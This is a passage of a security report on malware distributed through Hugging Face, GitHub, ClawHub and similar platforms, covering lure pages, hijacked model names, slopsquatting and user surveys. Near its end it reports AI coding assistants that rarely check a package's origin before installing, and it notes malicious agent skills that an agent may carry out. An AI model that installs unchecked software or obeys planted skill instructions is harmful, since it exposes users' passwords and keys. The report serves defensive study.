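Case reports cannot establish how common these attacks are. The four large campaigns reported in 2026 could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. The reports also over-represent careless or conspicuous attackers. Pluto found the false Qwen2 models through forgotten backup files, JFrog learned about the ARTEX agent from secrets the agent had accidentally published, and the false Privacy Filter was at the top of a public list. Researchers might never notice a competent attacker who put malware in an obscure model to target a single company, and the company might choose not to disclose the attack.

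The scanners' record in these cases is poor partly because researchers have little reason to write about a malicious file that a scanner catches soon after upload and that few people download. The reports show that attackers can get past Hugging Face's scanners, but the share of attacks that do so is unknown.

Most of the victims are unknown too. None of the discoverers of the four main campaigns named a person or company that had lost anything. This is only weak evidence that there were no losses, especially for the fake Privacy Filter. Someone whose cryptocurrency disappears may not suspect a script they ran weeks earlier, and would have little reason to if it displayed convincing training results.

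Removal times measured from a report can also make a platform look faster than it was, because malware can do harm from the moment of upload. Hugging Face usually acted within about a day of a report. ReversingLabs did not say how long the two models it found had already been online. The first known repositories in the Privacy Filter campaign went up 13 days before HiddenLayer's warning.

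## Incident reports: links, download pages and reused names

Some attacks do not involve a harmful model. A page on a model-sharing platform may send visitors to malware on another website, or a link that was once safe may lead to a new owner's files.

### Why attackers want a well-known address

Anyone with an account can publish a Space on Hugging Face, but visitors who recognise the site's name may assume that someone has checked what it hosts. *Reputation Radar #22* (2026), from the security company Reput.io, describes attackers using Hugging Face and GitHub as free hosting with a good reputation. Some used Hugging Face's AI site builder to make phishing pages, which trick people into entering their passwords.

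Hugging Face's good reputation also gets links past network filters. Many companies block websites with a bad reputation, but a company whose staff download models from Hugging Face cannot easily block the whole site. Blocking only part of it is hard because the traffic is encrypted. Unless a filter decrypts the traffic, it can detect which website someone is visiting but not which page, so it cannot distinguish a repository full of malware from one by a famous developer.

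Spaces are easier to single out because each has its own web address, as Gu, Pu and colleagues explain in *Your Space is My Zone* (2026). A company can block that address, but only once it knows about the Space, and attackers can create thousands of Spaces in a few days.

### Game cheats on Hugging Face and GitHub

On 1 December 2026, JFrog reported 3,501 Spaces tied to 1,559 GitHub repositories, all advertising cheats, bots and similar tools for computer games. These lure pages needed no AI because Spaces can serve ordinary web pages, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). The Spaces were on 175 mostly older accounts, some of them probably hijacked. These accounts also had 201 model repositories, some with similar lure pages and others empty.

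The campaign came in at least three waves. Antipov (2026), in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд*, dates the first traces to 25 November. GitHub removed about 500 repositories from the next wave, along with their accounts. On the night of 29 November the attackers started again and published a new repository about every 30 seconds for 11 hours.

JFrog followed one lure all the way to its payload. It was a supposed tool for Roblox, an online gaming platform, and the path had four steps:

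1. The Space linked to a GitHub repository.
2. A download file in the repository sent the visitor to an outside website, which imitated the official release page of a Windows program.
3. That page offered two ways to install the tool. The visitor could paste a command into Windows, which would fetch and run code from another server, or download a password-protected archive containing an installer.
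4. The installer decoded a hidden program and ran it in the computer's memory.

Visiting the pages did no harm by itself; the theft began only when the visitor ran the installer or the command. Security researchers call the trick with the pasted command ClickFix. The victim starts the malware by hand, which avoids some of the warnings shown when someone opens a downloaded program. Mir2k's altered chat templates also relied on people's habit of running pasted commands. The password on the archive was probably also meant to avoid detection, since most scanners cannot look inside a locked archive.

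The hidden program was an infostealer that JFrog could not match to any known family. It collected passwords, cookies, browsing history and clipboard text, took screenshots, and copied the session data that keeps players logged in to Roblox and the game store Steam. It read the address of its control server from a smart contract, a small program stored on the Ethereum blockchain. The attackers had changed this contract 14 times, so blocking one server would have stopped the infostealer only until they entered the next address.

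The attackers had also faked several signs of trustworthiness. GitHub users can star repositories they like, and many people treat a high star count as a recommendation. The attackers' accounts gave each other about 340,000 stars, or some 200 per repository. The attackers also put a badge on the release page claiming that none of 72 antivirus programs had found a problem, but no scan report supported this.

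The page also displayed a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Unlike the badge, the checksum was genuine and matched the download, but this proved only that visitors had received the file the attackers intended.

Nobody has established how many people the campaign infected. The headline's figure of more than 5,000 is a count of Spaces and repositories. Researchers can't use the smart contract to count infected computers, because reading it leaves no public record. JFrog recovered only one payload, from the installer, and could not obtain the one that the pasted command would have fetched. The other pages may well have led to the same infostealer, but that is a guess based on one example.

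Hugging Face blocked the pages after JFrog reported them. On 2 December, Antipov could not yet confirm that GitHub had removed all the newest repositories.

In an earlier case involving game cheats, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a new version of the Windows malware Blitz in early 2025. The malware spread through cheats that contained hidden malicious code, and its developer used Hugging Face Spaces to host files and part of the system for controlling infected computers. People who install cheats are probably easier to fool than most, because genuine cheats also come from unofficial sites and often set off antivirus warnings.

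### Platforms as storage for malware and stolen data

A victim may never see the platform that stores the malware. In April 2026, Satou's *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* described a malicious JavaScript package on npm called js-logger-pack. The package was presented as a tool to help programmers record what their software was doing, and its visible code did roughly that.

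The harmful part was a script that ran during installation. It started a downloader in the background, so the installation appeared to finish normally. The downloader fetched one of four programs from a public Hugging Face repository, depending on whether the computer ran Windows, Linux or one of two kinds of macOS. All four contained the same malicious code.

Once installed, the malware recorded keystrokes and clipboard text and accepted commands from the attacker, who could search the computer for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked the Hugging Face repository for new versions of itself. It installed these without verifying a checksum or signature, so anyone who gained control of the repository could have replaced the malware on every infected computer.

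The malware also used Hugging Face to store stolen data. When the attacker chose a folder, the malware compressed it and uploaded it to a private dataset, using an access token the attacker supplied. The attacker's server never had to store these files, and the upload looked like ordinary traffic to Hugging Face, as in the ARTEX campaign that ThreatRoundup described.

Scanning models does little to prevent this use of a platform, because the public repository contained programs but no model, and the private datasets contained victims' files rather than malware. VPNCentral's *MicrosoftSystem64 Malware Uses Hugging Face Datasets to Steal Data From Developers* makes a similar point about JFrog's scanner and names four other logging packages that researchers have linked to the campaign.

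The repository's history listed a real executive at an unrelated company as the author of the malicious changes. Satou concluded with high confidence that the attacker had planted the name to mislead investigators. Git lets people enter any author name, so a respected name in a repository's history is weak evidence of who wrote the code.

### Malicious add-ons for AI agents

Attackers have used similar methods on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for the AI agent software OpenClaw. These add-ons, called skills, are instructions, sometimes with scripts, that help an agent perform a task. They contain no weights, so the choice between pickle and safetensors doesn't affect them. The closest equivalent among shared models is a repository whose owner asks users, in its description, to run a setup script.

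VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* lists warning signs for defenders. Before installation, these include a skill that asks the user to install a password-protected archive or that links to a program from an unverified GitHub page. Afterwards, they include disguised PowerShell commands, unfamiliar scheduled tasks, and new Microsoft Defender exceptions that nobody approved. The list also includes Hugging Face repositories that hold programs unrelated to AI, which suggests that attackers used the platform for storage in this case too.

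A lure page has to persuade a person, whereas an agent may read a skill's instructions and carry them out itself. Pluto Security's advice to keep untrusted models away from passwords and keys therefore matters even more for agents, which may be able to use them.

### Old model names with new owners

Programs usually identify a Hugging Face model by its publisher's name followed by the model's name. In September 2025, Unit 42 reported that anyone could register a publisher's name after the publisher deleted its account. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old model's name, and every program that still downloaded the model by that name would get the replacement.

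A program that requests a deleted model gets an error until someone takes over the name, so its users can tell that something has changed. They get no error if the publisher transferred the model to another account before deleting its old account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If an attacker then registers the old publisher's name and recreates the model there, the redirection stops and the same request fetches the attacker's version. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* notes that this may raise less suspicion because the service is never interrupted.

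Unit 42 tested the problem on Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models. The service offered models from Hugging Face and put a green check mark beside those Google had verified would run. Some of these models came from publishers that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it, which had limited permissions.

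The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave the researchers the deployment's permissions. Unit 42 also found vulnerable models on Kaggle and vulnerable references in thousands of open-source projects. The researchers removed their malicious code after each demonstration. Their report shows that the attack works but describes no criminal use of it.

After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose publishers had disappeared and stopped users from deploying them. Unit 42 described no equivalent fix at Microsoft and warned that the risk remained. In 2026, Gu and colleagues still described Hugging Face as allowing people to reuse deleted account names. They recommend that platforms restrict the reuse of important names, as GitHub does.

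An attacker can also claim a name before its intended owner does. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes such a flaw in the software that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI. The software checked that a storage folder with the expected name existed, but not that it belonged to the customer. VPNCentral's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison* explains that an outsider who knew or guessed the customer's project ID could create the folder first and replace the uploaded model with a malicious one. The flaw affected versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, and VPNCentral advises using version 1.148.0 or later.

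### Web addresses of deleted Spaces

Spaces have another naming problem. Hugging Face forms a Space's web address by joining the publisher's name and the Space's name with a hyphen, but either name can also contain hyphens. A Space called "chat-demo" from the publisher "anna" and one called "demo" from "anna-chat" would therefore have the same address. While the first exists, Hugging Face adds random characters to the second one's address. If the first disappears, a new Space from the other publisher can take over the original address.

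This matters because other websites can embed a Space in their own pages. A school might display a translation demo, for example, and not notice when the developer deletes it. Whoever then claimed the demo's address could show visitors a fake login form or a download link on the school's page, which they would have reason to trust.

Gu and colleagues counted 5,069 deleted Spaces in 30 days in spring 2025. They used a search engine for website code to find 152 websites that embedded Spaces. Nine of these websites (5.9%) embedded a deleted Space whose address an attacker could claim. The real number of exposed sites is probably higher, because the search engine covers only part of the web. The researchers did not report that anyone had attacked these sites by claiming a deleted Space's address.

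The team found a second weakness that could harm a name's next owner. Someone could register a name that an organisation was likely to want, create a private Space, obtain an access token and then delete everything. The token remained valid for 24 hours. If the organisation created a Space with the same full name in that time, the token would open it, even if it was private.

The attacker would have to guess both parts of the name. The first is often easy to guess because 4,329 of the 8,462 organisations with Spaces used the same name as an organisation on GitHub. But only 515 of those organisations' 10,548 Spaces had exactly the same name as one of their GitHub repositories. Since the attacker would also have to keep renewing the token, the method seems practical only against a carefully chosen target.

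### Package names that chatbots invent

Running a model usually requires several Python packages, and people often ask a chatbot which ones to install. Sometimes the chatbot recommends a package that does not exist. An attacker who registers the invented name can deliver malware to anyone who follows the recommendation. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

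In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put almost 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Churilov cites a study of 2024's models in which the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Newer models may name fewer nonexistent packages, and so may agents that look up a package before recommending it.

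All five models generated the same 104 made-up package names. An attacker who registered one could therefore reach people using different companies' chatbots, although PyPI and npm block outsiders from registering some of them. Just over half of the names differed from a real package's name by a single character.

Six months later, Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, and that at least one of those registrations carried malware. He had accidentally left the list of 104 names public during that time, which let him check whether publication attracted attackers. Someone had registered one name on the list, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, but there was clearly no rush to register the published names.

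The models suggested at least 23 names that had already been used for malware, which PyPI and npm had since removed. On npm, official placeholders occupied 13 of these names, so attackers could not register them again. Hugging Face could protect the names of deleted publishers in much the same way.

Checking that a package exists is a poor test of whether it is the right one. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector for invented package names. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. It is safer to start from the real project's website or documentation and follow its installation instructions.

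### Fixed versions and checksums

Unit 42's first recommendation against name reuse is version pinning, which means specifying an exact version. On Hugging Face, the user specifies a commit, an entry in the repository's history with an identifier computed from its contents. If an attacker acquires the publisher's name, the new repository will not contain that commit, and the program will stop with an error instead of loading the attacker's files. An attacker could make the identifier match by copying the original repository, but the program would then load the original files.

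The user has to specify the commit itself, because the repository's owner can move a label such as "main" or "v1" to different files.

Pinning preserves whatever the chosen version contains, including any malware. Versions 1.1.0 to 1.1.27 of js-logger-pack were all malicious, so pinning any of them would have installed the same malicious package each time. Pinning also covers only the files in that version. The package's script downloaded its payload from Hugging Face, where the attacker could change it without changing the package.

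Checksums have similar limits. If a developer publishes a model's checksum on its own website, someone who downloads a copy elsewhere can confirm that nobody has altered it. But a match doesn't show what the file does, because malware has a checksum too. If the file and the checksum come from the same page, whoever controls the page can replace both, so a match shows only that the download wasn't damaged.

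| Problem | Does a fixed version or a trusted checksum help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Lure pages for game cheats | No, because the visitor never had a safe version to begin with | Refusing to paste commands from a web page |
| A package that fetches malware from a platform | No, if the package was malicious from the start | Blocking scripts that run during installation |
| A malicious skill for an AI agent | Only if someone has reviewed that exact version and it downloads nothing else | Keeping the agent away from passwords and keys |
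| A model name with a new owner | Yes, if the user fixed the version before the name changed hands | Keeping a private copy of the model |
| The address of a deleted Space | No, because an embedded page shows whatever is now at the address | Removing the link; retiring old addresses |
| An invented package name | No, because the name was wrong from the start | Following the real project's own instructions |

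A pinned model can still disappear if its publisher deletes it. For important systems, Unit 42 recommends scanning the model and then keeping a copy in storage that the user controls. It also advises companies to search their code for references to models whose publishers are gone, including in comments, examples and default settings, where old names can go unnoticed.

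## What people who download models believe: surveys and interviews

Pinning a version or reading a chat template takes effort, so people are unlikely to do either unless they think a model could be dangerous. Few researchers have asked users directly whether they think so. Most studies of how people choose models focus on quality and mention security only in passing.

### How much a setting reassures people

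Digregorio and colleagues, who found the flaws in Keras and Skops, also surveyed people about such protections. They recruited participants through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and companies, without telling them that the study was about security. Sixty-two people answered, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared a model. Thirty-three of them worked mainly in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and eleven in related fields.

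The survey had 14 multiple-choice questions. The central ones showed participants four short Python scripts for loading a shared model and asked them to rate their comfort with each from 1 to 10. Two scripts used Keras and differed only in whether safe mode was on. The other two used PyTorch, one with restricted loading (the `weights_only` setting) on and the other with it off. Participants who felt uneasy could choose from several reasons, such as biased data, ethical concerns or cybersecurity.

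| Script | Average comfort, out of 10 | Participants worried that the file could run code, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode off | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, safe_mode on | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

The increases in comfort are unlikely to be due to chance, especially for Keras (p = 0.000000003, compared with 0.005 for PyTorch). Participants were right to prefer the protected versions, since both settings block the simplest attacks, but safe mode seems to have reassured them too much. With it on, 40 of the 44 participants from outside cybersecurity reported no worry about the file running code, although the researchers had found three ways to bypass it. Even among the nine security specialists, only four were worried.

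The word "safe" may partly explain this. With the protections off, a malicious file can run code in either library, yet many more participants worried about Keras than about PyTorch. In a script, "safe_mode=False" reads almost like a warning, while "weights_only=False" sounds like a technical detail. A name can therefore make people trust one setting too much and worry too little when another is off.

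However, the survey cannot separate the effect of the setting's name from the effect of what it does. The researchers told participants that a weights-only file needs a model definition from elsewhere, possibly from shared code, which adds a real risk. A better test would show the same setting to different groups under different names. Each participant also rated both versions of a script, which may have drawn more attention to the setting than it would get in ordinary work.

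The survey also asked about platforms such as Hugging Face that scan uploads, and 39 of the 53 participants (74%) said using one would make them more comfortable. They may trust the scanners, the platform's name, or both. A little extra comfort is reasonable because scanners catch some malware, but too much would be a mistake, since Hugging Face had labelled two of the researchers' own attacks "Safe".

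### What developers think trust_remote_code means

The name trust_remote_code is much more explicit than safe_mode, but people still misunderstand the setting. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) analysed about 600 developer discussions from GitHub, Stack Overflow, and the Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub forums. Many users thought the setting only let the software read a model's descriptive data. Others confused it with choosing a model version, so they may have believed they had fixed the code to one version when they had only allowed it to run.

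Some developers understood the danger and tried to avoid it by editing model files by hand, changing the loading library or asking its maintainers to officially include the model's code. Others feared malicious code but did not know which files would run or whether anyone had checked them.

These discussions show which misunderstandings exist but not how common they are, because people mostly post when something has gone wrong. The two researchers who sorted the posts also agreed only moderately on how to classify them. Some of the confusion is understandable. Hugging Face displays warnings about custom code, but Siddiq and colleagues point out that the loading instructions users copy from a model's page don't include one.

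### How people choose a model

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Hugging Face users about how they selected models. These were unusually active users. The researchers had contacted the people who had published the most models, and nine of the 12 had paid accounts. Almost all considered popularity important. One said that many downloads made a model a good starting point, and another thought popular models were usually well maintained. Participants also commonly chose models from large technology companies, whose training data they considered carefully cleaned.

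Their main complaints were about quality. Ten said that models lacked important details, and nine had found that models did not perform as their publishers claimed. Only three mentioned security or privacy risks.

A larger study three years later produced a very different ranking. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who had published models on Hugging Face and 95 who had used its models in software on GitHub. They asked how important ten kinds of information were in choosing a model. These are the shares of the second group, the users, who rated each one "critical":

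| Information | Users who called it critical |
|---|---|
| Model size | 40.3% |
| Documentation | 37.5% |
| Licence | 34.7% |
| Test results or leaderboards | 26.4% |
| Which earlier model it derives from | 25.0% |
| Example code | 22.2% |
| Label for the model's task | 19.4% |
| Download or usage figures | 13.9% |
| Known organisation | 12.5% |
| Likes and other signs of popularity | 8.3% |

The studies asked different questions, so their results don't show that people stopped caring about popularity between 2023 and 2026. Jiang's team asked about popularity alongside maintenance and quality, while Ajibode's team included practical requirements such as size and licence. A model that doesn't fit on the user's computer is useless to them, however popular it is. People may also rely on popularity without thinking of it as a criterion. Someone who sorts a list by downloads and then compares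 the documentation of the first five models has already used popularity to exclude thousands of others.

Answers about reputation in the 2026 survey were similarly inconsistent. Only 12.5% of users called a known organisation critical when choosing a model, but 24.2% said they used an organisation's reputation to verify the model theirs was derived from. The gap was wider among publishers, at 9.8% and 48%. The questions are not identical, but reputation evidently matters more than the ranking suggests.

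Security was also a minority concern when Ajibode and colleagues asked participants to pick their three main worries from a list of eleven. Among users, 18.9% chose security flaws in a model's weights or code, as did 22% of publishers. More users (42.1%) chose performance that did not match the publisher's claims. Participants who left security out may still worry about it, but less than about the three concerns they chose. Their priorities are understandable, since disappointing models are far more common than malicious ones.

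The survey's ten kinds of information did not include a scanner's verdict or a file format, so it cannot show whether people look at either before downloading. The answers to the single question that Digregorio's team asked about platforms are the most direct evidence on scanners.

Test scores appeal to people who lack the time or knowledge to compare models themselves. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people who worked for the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. They said that seeing raw leaderboard scores would make them more inclined to pick the top model, even though they struggled to relate those scores to their own projects.

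### What people check for themselves

Users do test models, mainly to find out whether they work. Jiang's interviewees typically downloaded a few candidates, trained them further on their own data and compared the results. Ajibode's participants described searching GitHub and community discussions for missing details, running small experiments, and switching to another model if they were still unsure.

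These tests are a sensible way to judge quality but come too late to prevent many attacks. Users have to load a model to measure its accuracy, and by then a malicious pickle or custom script will already have run. Comparing five models also means running files from up to five publishers. Testing in an isolated environment would solve much of this problem. One participant in the 2026 survey mentioned containment as part of responding to a flawed model, but the survey did not measure how many people isolate a model before first running it.

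Direct inspection is less common. To verify which earlier model theirs was derived from, 40% of users relied on the platform's tags and descriptions and 34.7% on academic papers. Only 14.7% audited the model by hand or inspected its weights, and 11.6% did not check. Because the question was about a model's origins, even the users who inspected their models may not have been looking for malware.

Companies with security staff also have trouble deciding which models to trust. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) describes an industry meeting where one participant called it an open problem to verify that a model came from its claimed publisher and that nobody had tampered with it. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants a year later still had difficulty choosing outside models they could trust.

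### A choice between two repositories

Suppose a user wants a version of a well-known chat model small enough for a laptop. She finds two repositories (both imaginary), each with a GGUF file supposedly derived from the same original.

| Sign | Repository A | Repository B | What the sign establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | An unfamiliar person | An organisation with a name like the original developer's | Which account published the files, but not who controls it |
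| Verified badge | None | None | Very little when it is missing |
| Downloads | 400 | 90,000 | How many times people or programs requested the files |
| Likes | 6 | 700 | How many accounts clicked the button |
| Description | Two paragraphs | Several pages, with test scores and a link to the developer's paper | What the publisher wrote or copied |
| Scan result | No issue | No issue | That the scanners reported nothing in what they were able to check |
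| Files | One GGUF file | A GGUF file and a setup script that the page tells users to run | What the user would be running |

Repository B looks better on almost every sign people say they use. Its publisher's name sounds right, but anyone can register a name that resembles another. A verified badge would have been more useful. Jiang's team explains that an organisation gets one by showing that it controls a particular web domain. The badge makes impersonation harder, but Siddiq's team notes that it is not a security audit. A missing badge proves little, because only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.2%) had one in the 2022 data.

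A model's download count is a poor measure of how many people have used it successfully. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open language models, explains that any request to the address hosting a model's files counts as a download, including requests by automated programs. Likes suggest approval, but *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) points out that they don't measure use and that people may like a model for its novelty or documentation. Attackers can also fake both numbers.

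Even if a model's popularity were real, it would be a poor guide to quality, let alone safety. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested 500 Hugging Face models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The popular ones did not necessarily perform better, and about 88% of the publishers had overstated their model's performance. The scores on B's page therefore need checking even if its publisher is honest.

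Long documentation is also weak evidence that a model is safe. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared 66,909 models and found a correlation between documentation and popularity. Popular models had longer descriptions, more code examples, and more links to papers and code. An attacker can copy all of these features from a real model's page, as the publisher of the false Privacy Filter did.

The setup script is the most useful clue because the user can judge it without trusting the publisher. A GGUF file is self-contained, so a standard model should not need a script from the same repository. The script is a good reason to reject B, but A may still be unsafe, so the user would have to compare A's chat template with the original and check the file for extra data.

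A link from the original developer's website would be better evidence than any sign in the table, because it would show that the developer endorses the repository. It would not help if someone had hijacked the developer's account, because the link would still lead there and the account would still have the same name, badge and download count.

### Who is missing from the studies

These surveys and interviews cover only people who agreed to take part. About 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users whom Ajibode's team invited completed the survey. The team could contact only people with a public email address, and nearly half of the invitations went unopened. Digregorio's team describes its results as indicative because the sample was small. People who accept an invitation to discuss model sharing may well be more careful than those who ignore it, in which case checking is even less common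 than these results suggest.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) found that developers expressed interest in the safer safetensors format. But when Hugging Face's conversion tool offered publishers a ready-made safetensors copy of their model, most ignored the offer. Some may have done so out of caution, because anyone could trigger an offer for any public model, so some publishers received unsolicited offers to change their files.

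The largest gap in this research concerns hobbyists who run models at home. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) covers 134 discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models on one's own computer. Members valued privacy, control and freedom from the restrictions of commercial models, and many found the software hard to install. The study was not about malware, so it can't show how often members check a file before opening it.

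One forum member contrasted "trusted sources" such as Hugging Face and GitHub with "a random torrent", and worried that regulation would push models onto less secure channels. That concern is reasonable, but the member also treated whole platforms as trustworthy, when anyone with an account can publish on them.

The advice to download models only from the original developer suits companies but is hard for these users to follow. Members of the forum wanted "uncensored" models and relied on volunteers to shrink large models for home computers, and the original developer may publish neither kind. The malicious GGUF models of November 2026 were aimed at this demand.

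A growing share of these decisions may not involve a person. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested six AI models as assistants that installed research software. Five of them looked at the available evidence of a package's origin at most once, and the sixth did so nine times. One of the five never looked in 1,200 trials. The study covered software packages rather than shared models, but an assistant that skips these checks for packages may well skip them for models too. The paper recommends making the surrounding program verify every installation automatically, instead of relying on the AI model to decide when to check.

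## What platforms require accounts for, and what they check

Anyone can browse Hugging Face and ModelScope and download most of their public models without an account. Both platforms require an account to publish models, and Hugging Face also requires one to download gated models. Logging in is therefore not a general safeguard for people who download models. It matters more for publishers, although a new publisher has to prove very little.

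### Who has to log in

| Activity | Hugging Face | ModelScope |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing public models | No account needed | No account needed |
| Downloading public models | No account needed | No account needed for most models |
| Downloading gated models | Account needed; the model's authors receive the user's name and email address | Not stated |
| Publishing | Account needed | Account needed |

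According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), even logged-out visitors can open a shared link to a filtered list of models. The evidence for ModelScope is a little less direct. ModelScope used to tell users in its description of the platform that they could download most models "without account registration". The description that came with its software in July 2026 no longer mentions registration, but ModelScope still tells users that most models are public and can be downloaded directly from the website. For publishing, however, *Source code for swift.hub.api*, from a software library that can upload models to ModelScope, includes a check that stops the program with an error if the user has not logged in.

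Kaggle, Civitai, Ollama and ClawHub set their own rules, so users should not assume that the ones in the table apply there.

Opening a Hugging Face account requires an email address, a password, a username and a full name. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) require these details to be accurate. An individual must be at least 13 years old, and an organisation must be a registered legal entity. The age rule was still in force in May 2026, according to *Account Eligibility and Age Restriction*, a page in ConductAtlas' independent archive of companies' terms. ConductAtlas adds that Hugging Face relies on what users say about their age.

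Hugging Face's list of required details does not include a phone number or an identity document, and its terms set no waiting period before a first upload. The email address is the only detail that Hugging Face clearly checks, at least for some features. Hugging Face's *Moderation* states that users need a confirmed address before they can block someone. Confirming an address proves only that the account holder can read messages sent there, so the full name could still be invented.

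Companies on Hugging Face's most expensive plan can require everyone who visits the site through the company's network to log in, according to Hugging Face's *Network Security*. Hugging Face's engineers and the company's administrators first verify the network addresses by hand. A company could use the login requirement to find out which employee downloaded a malicious model, although Hugging Face does not give that as its purpose.

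### Why platforms ask for accounts

Hugging Face is most explicit about controlling the load on its servers. It limits how many requests each user can make, which it says protects the platform's "integrity" and keeps it available to as many people as possible. For anonymous visitors, the limit applies to each IP address, so people who share an office connection may use up each other's allowance.

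Hugging Face also limits how often users can create repositories, change files and post comments. It does not publish these limits because they change too often. The limits may slow an attacker who uses one account, but would do less against a campaign like the game-cheat one, which spread 3,501 Spaces over 175 accounts.

Platforms require accounts for gated models so that authors can control who uses their work. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes authors who want to share an early research model with a few people before its wider release, and others who grant access only after a payment. An author can ask for details such as the user's company, country and intended use, and can require the user to accept a licence. When Meta first released Llama 2, it took requests through a form on its own website. If a licence forbids distribution in the European Union, authors can also exclude users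 there, and Hugging Face infers each user's location from their IP address.

These uses have little to do with malware. Hugging Face asks some account holders for payment details so it can bill them, which also has little to do with malware. The terms do not explain the minimum age, but ConductAtlas plausibly infers a connection to an American law that requires parental consent before a company collects personal information from children under 13.

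Hugging Face's terms make users solely responsible for anything done with their account and require them to report a suspected break-in immediately. The company can remove users' content and suspend them. These rules let it trace an upload to an account and act against it, which is probably one reason publishers have to log in. But that is an inference, because Hugging Face does not present the login requirement as a defence against malware. The company can also learn little about a publisher from an account with a false name.

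GitHub describes a login as a defence against malware. When someone uses the site to deliver malware to victims, GitHub may restrict the content. In most of these rare cases it puts the content behind a login, and it removes the content only as a last resort. It also tries to contact the project's owners, offers them an appeal and keeps the restriction temporary where it can. GitHub does not want to purge all dual-use material, which is code that can help both attackers and defenders. A login suits this aim because it hinders automatic downloads by malware but still lets researchers study the code.

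Hugging Face could do something similar by gating a repository. In an older description of its moderation, it listed gating as one possible response when users flag a model as high risk. The others were to show the model less prominently, ask its owner to make it private, or disable access.

Accounts could also make it possible to warn people who have downloaded malware, though neither Hugging Face nor ModelScope gives this as a reason for requiring them. The author of a gated model can download a report of everyone who has requested access, with their names, email addresses and request times. If an attacker hijacked the author's account and replaced the model with malware, the author could later use the report to warn these people. The author of an ordinary public model gets no such report.

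The same report creates a risk, because the publisher of a malicious model could gate it and collect the email addresses of everyone who requests access. Users who request access to any gated model give their details to its publisher as well as to Hugging Face.

### From upload to warning

Publishing a model on Hugging Face takes five steps:

1. The publisher logs in. A program that uploads files uses an access token instead of a password.
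2. The publisher creates a repository and makes it public or private. Anyone on the internet can see a public repository, but only its owner and members of the owner's organisation can change it.
3. The publisher uploads the files, which Git records as a commit.
4. The commit triggers the platform's scans.
5. The results appear as badges beside the files. If a scan marks any file as unsafe, Hugging Face also displays a warning to users.

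The only checks before publication are the login and the limits on how much a user can upload or create, and scanning comes afterwards. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Hugging Face does not describe holding files back until they are scanned, so people can apparently download them before then.

Hugging Face says a scan can take up to a few minutes, but some results for the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 were still missing after three days. A missing badge is therefore a reason to wait or to check the file another way.

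Hugging Face runs two scans of its own, using ClamAV, a free antivirus program, and PickleScan. It acknowledges that ClamAV does not detect attacks that use pickle's instructions. It highlights any suspicious functions that PickleScan finds. According to Hugging Face, JFrog adds its own results, and so does Protect AI's Guardian for files in public repositories. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

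Hugging Face says it scans every file, but KIberblick pointed out that language model weights often exceed the antivirus scan's size limit. A user who sees no warning on such a file may wrongly assume that the antivirus program examined all of it.

Hugging Face does not seem to block downloads of files flagged as suspicious. It describes showing users a message and advises the repository's owner to remove the file, but doesn't mention blocking downloads. Its pages about JFrog and Protect AI also link to a demonstration repository with a flagged file, to show what a scanner's report looks like. At least in that case, the flag has not led to automatic removal.

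People who load models through Python or a desktop app may also miss the warning, since they may never open the page that displays it. A company that wants to block downloads flagged as unsafe needs its own software to do so.

If the owner removes the flagged file, Hugging Face shows the repository as safe again. But deleting a file from the latest version does not by itself delete it from earlier ones, so anyone who has pinned an earlier version could still download it. Users should therefore check the exact version they plan to download, not just the label at the top of the page.

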